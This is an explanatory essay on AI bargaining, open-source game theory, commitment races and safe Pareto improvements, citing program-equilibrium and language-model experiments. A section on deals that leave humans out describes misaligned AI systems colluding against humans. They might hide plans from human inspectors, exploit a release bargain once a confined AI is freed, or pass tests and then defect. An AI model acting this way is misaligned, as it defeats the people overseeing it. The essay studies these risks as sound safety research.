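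Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, verified such results with the proof checker Lean, using versions of the programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots still cooperate if this limit is large enough. But two conditionally cooperative programs can read each other perfectly and still not both cooperate. For example, one program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. When it meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one of these programs gives the other. The same swap turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects.

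Transparency also doesn't guarantee that agents will choose the cooperative equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can't score more than 0 points, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Competition may still favour cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which high scorers became more common, and every population ended up fully cooperative. When they added two more kinds of program, 97.5 percent ended up fully cooperative.

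Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the concert game has no single obvious cooperative outcome. If one program agrees only to Bach and the other only to Stravinsky, they can read each other's code and see that they will choose different concerts, but this gives neither a reason to yield. Yudkowsky's fairness rule can limit the loss but does not specify which outcome is fair.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

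Agents may have secrets that they cannot safely reveal, even when revealing them would prevent a fight. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences.

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units and each would lose 10 by fighting. A would win a fight with probability 0.6 if B's army is weak and 0.3 if it is strong, and A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is weak. A weak B would let A have up to 70 units, and a strong B up to 40. Demanding 70 gets A an average of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 units, while demanding 40 gets A 40, because B would accept that whether weak or strong. A therefore demands 70, and the two sides fight if B is strong.

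A strong B expects 60 units from fighting. If B admitted inspectors, A would lower its demand to about 40, leaving B with the same 60. But A could then make a surprise attack on the weak point, gaining 15 units and leaving B 25 worse off. B therefore does better to keep its secret and fight.

With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals the secret only if A's program commits A to sharing the prize as agreed and not attacking the weak point. If they agree on 35 units for A and 65 for B, A gets 15 units more than it would by fighting, and B gets 5 more.

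DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when agents can read each other's code, they always have an efficient equilibrium available. Such equilibria can produce any feasible division that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that some loss is unavoidable, because that theorem assumes that traders can lie about what an object is worth to them, while these programs act only on information they can verify.

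To avoid checking each other forever, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs sometimes cooperate without checking. This makes them slightly exploitable. If they skip the check 1 percent of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Agents must be able to prove facts about themselves and prove that the code they show is what controls their behaviour. They must also have the same prior beliefs about each other's possible secrets, which may not be true of separately trained systems.

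Showing the code could give the secret away. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report back only what the agents had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. The agents would still need to agree on a box they both trusted. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system has the required abilities, and present their result as an ideal standard.

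### How much the agents need to see

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the FairBot result shows what programs can do when they are fully transparent to one another. Trained neural networks are much harder to read. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, and researchers cannot yet prove much by examining them about what a large model will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton think it is unclear whether separately trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

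But partial transparency may be enough for cooperation. In another experiment by Duclaux and colleagues, the programs received only an estimate of which program they were facing. They cooperated if they were confident enough that the other program was one they would cooperate with. In a version that required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the estimate removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the other program's identity. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required complete certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

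Each agent must also be able to tell from what it sees how the other will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, transparency adds no new equilibrium outcomes when neither player chooses at random. Testing a rival's behaviour can therefore fail, since a system that can recognise tests could pass many of them and still defect in a real interaction.

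### What language models can read

Language models can judge what code will do without proving it. Earlier programs were bad at this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code, but the top three made no use of their opponents' code and played at random.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names that gave away the strategy. Its accuracy fell only to 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

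That level of accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a model reads the other player's program, predicts its move correctly with probability a, and copies the predicted move. With the payoffs above, a program that cooperates gets 2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1 points on average, and one that defects gets 3(1 − a). Cooperating earns more points when a is above two-thirds. But o4-mini achieved its accuracy on code that nobody wrote to deceive it, and a rival could look for the kinds of program that it misreads.

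Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. The copies could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own ten times. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. The deceptive and purely self-interested agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones.

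The researchers then calculated which types of agent would spread if higher scorers became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the purely self-interested agents took over.

These games are a weak test of whether reading code makes cooperation possible. Each program played ten rounds at a time, so it could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. The agents' first programs read their opponent's code the most, and later versions relied more on past behaviour. The agents could also rewrite their programs between games, so submitting a cooperative program did not commit them for long.

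Glass replaced the code with written descriptions of the players' strategies. In each round, one player either shares 60 units equally with another player or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' descriptions and decided what the first player's strategy would do. Two other models agreed with at least 96 percent of its decisions. The most successful of the nine strategies shared with another player only if that player would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

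Even when players could read each other's code, two strategies clashed over how to treat players who always shared. One took from these generous players because their generosity supports exploiters. The other took from anyone who would take from the generous players. The two strategies therefore took from each other every time, although each shared with some other players.

Each still collected 60 units over two rounds, the same total as if they had shared. But Glass assumes that each extra unit in a round is worth less than the one before, so collecting everything in one round was worth about 40 percent less to each. Both understood the other's norm, so better information could not have settled the disagreement.

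### Merging into one system

Two systems could avoid relying on each other's promises by giving their power to a successor that serves both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this to two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and miss some good deals because of private information. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the people running the combined company may pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, which could create a third AI to serve them both. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that AI systems could coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans by combining their utility functions, which measure numerically how much they want each outcome.

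In the simplest version, the successor maximises

w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B),

where U(A) and U(B) are the two systems' utility functions and w is the weight they agree to give A's. Once the successor is in control, neither system can break the agreement, even if one of them would otherwise have become much stronger. They could transfer their resources in small steps while both watched, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step.

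Merging enforces a deal, but the systems still have to choose how much weight their successor gives each side's values. In the earlier job negotiation, the candidate values salary at 40 points and the start date at 15, while the employer values salary at 15 and the start date at 40. With equal weights, the successor would give each side the issue it cares about more, and both would get 40 points. If the candidate's weight were above 8/11, the candidate would get both issues and the employer would get nothing. So the two sides would bargain over the weight as they would have bargained over the job.

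A trained network may also have no explicit utility function to combine. Its goals may be a collection of learned tendencies that vary with the situation. To merge, two systems would have to identify both sets of goals and then build a successor that reliably pursues them. This would require solving the alignment problem for their own goals, which humans have not done for theirs. Optimists reply that systems far more intelligent than humans could probably do this.

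Clifton mainly worries that AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival's mind or design a trustworthy successor. In the meantime, they might be little better than humans at overcoming distrust. Even a system that could build a more transparent successor might put it off if the work would let a rival get ahead. Verification may also always take a lot of computation, if the only way to learn how willing a complex rival is to fight is to run huge simulations of it.

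### Why the deal might leave humans out

If misaligned systems overcame these obstacles, they could use the same abilities to cooperate against humans. They might recognise that they reason alike, inspect each other's code or agree on a successor, while humans could do none of these things. They would also have a motive to exclude humans, because a deal with fewer parties leaves more for each.

Another argument for such an alliance, which doesn't depend on advanced technology, is that powerful parties tend to communicate with each other faster and more often than with weaker ones. For example, a tribe might offer to help one of two rival colonial powers against the other. The two powers may meet many times before the tribe next meets either of them, so the rival could hear of the offer and make the other power a better one before the tribe has a chance to respond.

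Humans who tried to play two AI systems, A and B, off against each other could face the same problem. If humans held 100 units and offered A 20 to protect them from B, B could offer A half of everything the two AIs seized together. Humans could raise their offer, but B could outbid them, since B gains from any alliance that leaves it a share.

The analogy is imperfect, because colonial powers also fought each other repeatedly, and A would have to trust B to share what they took. Unlike the tribe, humans also control the conditions in which they first run AI systems. When one system supervises another, humans want to prevent the two from cooperating. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, limiting what the programs could learn about each other prevented full cooperation. Developers might be able to prevent collusion the same way, though nobody has shown that this works on large models.

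Some people hope that advanced AI systems would keep a bargain with humans because they can see the benefits of cooperation. The objection is that they would cooperate only when it got them more of what they want. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with programs that cooperate only if it does, and exploits those that cooperate regardless. Humans who cannot read an AI system's intentions may end up cooperating regardless and being exploited.

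Suppose a confined AI system offers humans half of everything it gains if they release it. If humans can't tell an honest system from a dishonest one, they will treat both alike. Once released, an honest system keeps 50 units out of 100, while a dishonest one keeps all 100. If inspectors could catch a dishonest system with probability d and never rejected an honest one, a dishonest system would gain 100(1 − d) units on average, so honesty would be the better strategy if d were above one half. If humans asked for only 10 units, d would only have to be above 0.1, so smaller demands would need less reliable inspections.

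That calculation assumes the system doesn't know whether it will be caught. A system much more intelligent than its inspectors might see that they were looking in the wrong place and conclude that betrayal was safe. It could also hide its plans in parts of its design that only another advanced system would understand, so that other AI systems could trust it while it deceived humans. If humans could read its intentions well enough to prevent this, they could probably use that skill to build a system that wanted what they want, and would have little need for the bargain.

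## Agents that commit before they look

Two agents that have corrected their own mistakes and can read each other's code might still fight. Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to prevent a war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. When several settlements are possible, each side can hold out for a different one, and Torges thinks greater intelligence or bargaining skill does little to prevent this.

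Highly intelligent agents might try to agree on a rule for choosing a deal before they discuss the deal itself. But in Nash's barter, Bill does better under the largest-total rule and Jack does better under Nash's rule, so they would disagree about the rule just as they would about the ball. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down", since a further rule for choosing between rules would also favour one of them.

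The regress shows that reasoning alone may not end the dispute, but it doesn't show that the parties must fail to reach a deal. Jack would rather accept the deal that favours Bill than gain nothing, so Jack can end the argument at any point by giving way. Whether Jack gives way depends on what Jack expects Bill to do.

### When each side expects the other to yield

Suppose A and B divide 100 units, and each must choose between a soft demand and a firm one without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

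| | B is soft | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| A is soft | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A is firm | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

If A thinks B will be soft with probability q, a firm demand is worth 70q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 60q to A, and a soft one is worth 50q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 20q. The firm demand is better when q is above one half. If each side thinks the other will be soft with probability 0.6, each expects 46 units from being firm and 42 from being soft. So both are firm, and each gets 10. Together they get 80 units less than if both had been soft, although each expected to gain only 4 by being firm.

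Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Firm demands are harder to justify when a clash would be more destructive. If two firm demands led to a war worth −100 to each side, A would have to be about 87 percent sure that B was soft to justify a firm demand. We might therefore expect fewer clashes when the stakes are highest, but two agents that were each 90 percent sure that the other was soft would still go to war.

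Such beliefs can be correct. If 60 percent of agents are soft, perhaps because they dislike risk, then a belief of 0.6 is correct, and two firm agents will still meet in 16 percent of random pairings. But the belief can't be correct if every agent holds it and acts on it, because then every agent would be firm.

### Racing to be first

An agent can do better than guessing by committing first and making sure the other side knows. Once B learns that A cannot retreat from a firm demand, B must choose between 30 units and 10, so B gives way and A gets 70. B has the same reason to commit before A does. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes what can happen as a result in *The Commitment Races problem*.

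Kokotajlo considers agents that judge every action purely by its expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

Being first in this race depends more on what each agent knows than on clock time. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without hearing about it, A's commitment doesn't influence B. An agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little about its rivals, which is also when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned and thought more first, but each gains by committing earlier.

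Even purely defensive commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's rule allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and neither can back out of a war.

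The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may bind their successors during that delay.

One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, and could convince others that it had done so more easily than a human could. It might also worry less about its reputation. However, Kokotajlo does not consider disastrous commitments the default outcome, and is not certain that they are a big problem.

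### Why Bob may refuse to look

Agents that can read each other's programs might still have such accidents, even though they seem well placed to avoid them. Anthony DiGiovanni, also of the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines why in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). The paper describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who each choose a program to bargain for them. The program sets the agent's demands and what the agent will do if the talks fail, and it can take the other program into account. Before settling on a program, each agent can commit to part of its strategy, think further, or open and close channels for learning about the other's commitments.

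The model rules out private information and assumes that every commitment is credible, so it excludes Fearon's two main causes of war. It does allow Alice and Bob to predict each other incorrectly. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why these agents would not always make compatible demands.

Bob could look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. In the game above, he could then be firm if Alice is soft, and soft if she is firm. If there is a 60 percent chance that Alice is soft, Bob expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 units from looking, compared with 46 from being firm without looking.

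But Alice's program might check whether Bob looked. An agent that looks probably intends to adapt to what it finds, so Alice has a reason to be firm with any agent that looks. Bob would then find a firm demand, give way and get 30. If Bob thinks Alice's program does this with probability r, his expected payoff from looking is 54 − 24r, so he should commit without looking when r is above one third. Alice could also do this without such a program, by watching the server and locking in a firm demand as soon as Bob used it.

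Bob could instead choose a program without looking, but have it start with a firm demand and back down if that demand clashes with Alice's. Alice would again have a reason to be firm, because Bob's program would then back down and leave her with 70 units. Bob may therefore leave out the instruction to back down and accept the risk of a clash.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example of how programs can read each other and still fail to agree. Two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing.

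Each assistant thinks the other's program will probably insist on its own favourite slot but yield to a program that never yields. The best reply to such a program is one that never yields, so both assistants submit one. Neither program yields, and the meeting doesn't happen.

### Whether similar agents would choose alike

Alice and Bob might avoid this problem if each treated its own choice as evidence of the other's. If they were certain to choose alike, each would get 50 if both were soft and 10 if both were firm, so both would be soft. Under some decision theories, agents should reason this way even when they cannot communicate.

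DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a decision theory and still make decisions differently. They may have or notice different evidence, model the situation differently, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard.

In the example, however, even a weak link between the two choices would be enough to make being soft the better option for Bob. Suppose he thinks that with probability s the link will make Alice's choice match his, and that otherwise she chooses independently and is soft with probability 0.6. Being firm is then worth 46 − 36s to him, and being soft is worth 42 + 8s, so he should be soft if s is above about 9 percent. If he thought Alice was 90 percent likely to be soft when choosing independently, s would have to be above about 29 percent.

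DiGiovanni's argument is therefore strongest for agents that think they are very different from each other, or whose decision theory ignores their similarity. Copies of one system should have the least trouble. But current models may not reason this way, since copies of open-weight models did badly in one-round games where the players preferred different outcomes, even when they knew they were facing copies.

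### Whether capable agents would predict each other

Game theorists often predict that rational players will reach an equilibrium. Two firm demands are not an equilibrium, because either side would gain 20 units by yielding. DiGiovanni thinks this prediction is unsafe for AI bargaining, since an agent may avoid the information it needs to choose the best reply. He recommends working out what agents would plausibly believe about each other and how they would act on those beliefs.

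The main objection is that rational agents should have well-calibrated beliefs, since they can study each other's past behaviour and reason carefully about it. DiGiovanni replies that a rival's past behaviour may not show what it will do now. Its earlier choices depended on what it then believed about others, and those beliefs may have changed. Those choices may also have involved lower stakes or enforceable rules. This reply is more convincing for a first struggle over power than for the thousands of routine deals that AI agents may make, where past records should be a better guide.

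Another objection is that rational agents can predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents fall into several groups that reason differently, and that an agent can use this method to predict only members of its own group. He does not claim that conflict is inevitable, or that risking it is always rational.

### Agents that ignore the pressure

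Yudkowsky and Mikhail Samin, another writer on AI safety, think sound agents would rarely enter a commitment race. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing unfair demands responds the same way no matter when its rival committed. In the example, if A held firm, B would yield slightly less than two-thirds of the time. A would then expect slightly less than 2/3 × 70 + 1/3 × 10 = 50 units, so it would gain nothing by committing early. If rivals can foresee this, they have little reason to race.

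In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that this kind of policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if rivals choose their demands in response to it. A rival that has deliberately avoided looking does not respond to it. Suppose A thinks half of all agents follow Yudkowsky's rule and the rest always yield. A then expects about 60 units from being firm (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70), so it commits. If A meets an agent that follows the rule, they clash about a third of the time.

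A defender of the rule could answer that A misjudged the other agents and that a more intelligent system would not have. But systems may have to make their first high-stakes commitments before they are that intelligent, especially if they are racing.

Some people suggest that an agent can avoid racing to commit by being "updateless", which means following the policy that would have looked best before it received its current information. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to do. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never considered a rival's fairness norm. But two updateless agents would each ignore what they had learned about the other's demands, so they would again choose blindly in a game of Chicken.

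The two sides disagree mainly about how certain the outcome is. DiGiovanni also expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he objects to treating this as guaranteed, since some AI systems may have unusual values that make it worthwhile to gamble on an unfair demand.

### Making a clash less harmful

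If agents can't be sure of making compatible demands, they could still agree to make a clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced one way to do this, the safe Pareto improvement, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The parties can adopt one without agreeing on who should yield.

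For example, two sides that would have fought over territory could hold a lottery with the same odds of winning as the war. In the 100-unit contest from the first section, this would raise A's expected payoff from 50 to 60 and B's from 30 to 40.

The improvement can also leave some conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two agents bargaining over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. One demands a 50 percent share, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using such a device.

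DiGiovanni and his co-authors show how programs could arrange this. A renegotiation program first works out what both programs would do by default. If the result is bad for both and the two programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to the default. The two scheduling assistants could each propose the third slot in case they clash, and both would then get 1 instead of nothing. Unlike Bob's instruction to retreat, this offer no longer applies if the rival responds to it by demanding more.

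A better fallback can still lead agents to take more risks. Suppose two firm agents in the earlier game fall back on a deal worth 30 each instead of 10. If their demands stay the same, each gains 20. But a firm demand now never does worse than a soft one, so agents that would have been soft may become firm. Two agents that would have gotten 50 each would then get 30 each. Each agent therefore needs evidence that the better fallback hasn't raised the other's demands, which requires proof of how the other would have behaved without it.

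DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each agent prefers a program that guarantees it at least its worst payoff from any efficient deal, which is 30 in this game. The agents must choose their programs independently and be able to read each other's programs exactly. They must also believe that rivals won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying how far these conditions can be relaxed and thinks one of the programs needs changes because it offers its fallback too freely.

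Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, change all the payoffs in proportion so that players aren't tempted to demand more. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this on their own, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff.

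The players first commit to actions and payments that depend on which tokens they choose. Each then chooses "dare" or "swerve" as a token. If only the first player chooses "dare", the second player concedes and the first pays 3 units in return, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both choose "dare", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

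Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so neither player is worse off in any outcome. The incentives are unchanged, since in both versions a player should dare only if the other is more than five-sixths likely to swerve.

This method works only if the original game leaves some value unused. In the 100-unit game, three of the four outcomes already divide everything, so payments between the players cannot improve them, and improving only the fourth would change the incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players could get around this by selling an outside party a contract tied to the game's result. This makes an improvement possible in almost any game where the players' total payoff is not fixed.

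They also assume that players treat equivalent games alike. Ideal bargainers would have no reason to treat them differently, but trained models might. In the concert game, Llama and Qwen models mostly chose whichever option came first in the prompt. A model would undermine the arrangement if it dared more often because it was only choosing a token.

### Giving an agent a harmless target

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement gives an agent something harmless for others to threaten. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, such as preventing Alice from burning $100, and make it care about this as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and she carried out the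 threat, Bob would lose nothing.

This works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often and Alice believes that it will. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could respond this way in 101 scenarios. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning a model on the responses it gave to ordinary threats.

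A three-step procedure worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a separate conversation. The researchers separated the steps partly because a model might be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless. They did not test whether a rival would trust the agents to respond as intended.

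### How training could change the risk

Making agents more capable might not remove the risk of a clash, because even an ideal bargainer can hold firm if its evidence suggests the other side will probably yield. But training affects what agents expect of each other, when they commit and how much risk they accept.

Training could make clashes more likely by fixing an agent's bargaining habits early. An agent whose practice partners yielded 80 percent of the time would learn to be firm, because being firm would earn it an average of 58 units and being soft only 46. Two such agents from different developers would clash the first time they met. Torges notes that development could lock in beliefs or preferences about bargaining rules, by accident or on purpose, and that this could limit what more capable systems can do about them later.

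Early choices could also rule out safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced systems to use them by default, but is not confident of this. For example, a developer might sensibly guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

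Training could also make clashes less likely, for example by making agents more cautious. Suppose an agent counts every unit it falls short of 30 as a loss of two. It would then be firm only if it thought the probability that the other side was soft was at least two-thirds, so at 0.6 it would be soft. But cautious agents reward firm ones, since a rival that knows it faces a cautious agent can safely demand 70.

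An agent that can't bind itself is also less dangerous. If two agents make firm demands but neither has committed, either can gain 20 units by backing down once it sees the clash. They may waste time waiting for each other to concede, as in Abreu and Gul's model, but they can avoid a fight unless the first clash does irreversible damage. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been far more dangerous if she had been able to commit to it. Current language models often concede too easily and break their agreements, so they seem more likely to back down than to carry out a ruinous threat.

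Torges thinks developers may be better placed than their systems to prevent clashes, because they don't yet know which bargaining rule will favour them. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to get 70 or 30 units under each of two rules. It then expects an average of 50 from either rule and has little reason to insist on one. Developers could agree on similar training environments, use the same bargaining component or build one system together. In a close race, however, they may make these design choices before they know what their rivals have chosen, and end up with systems that follow different rules.
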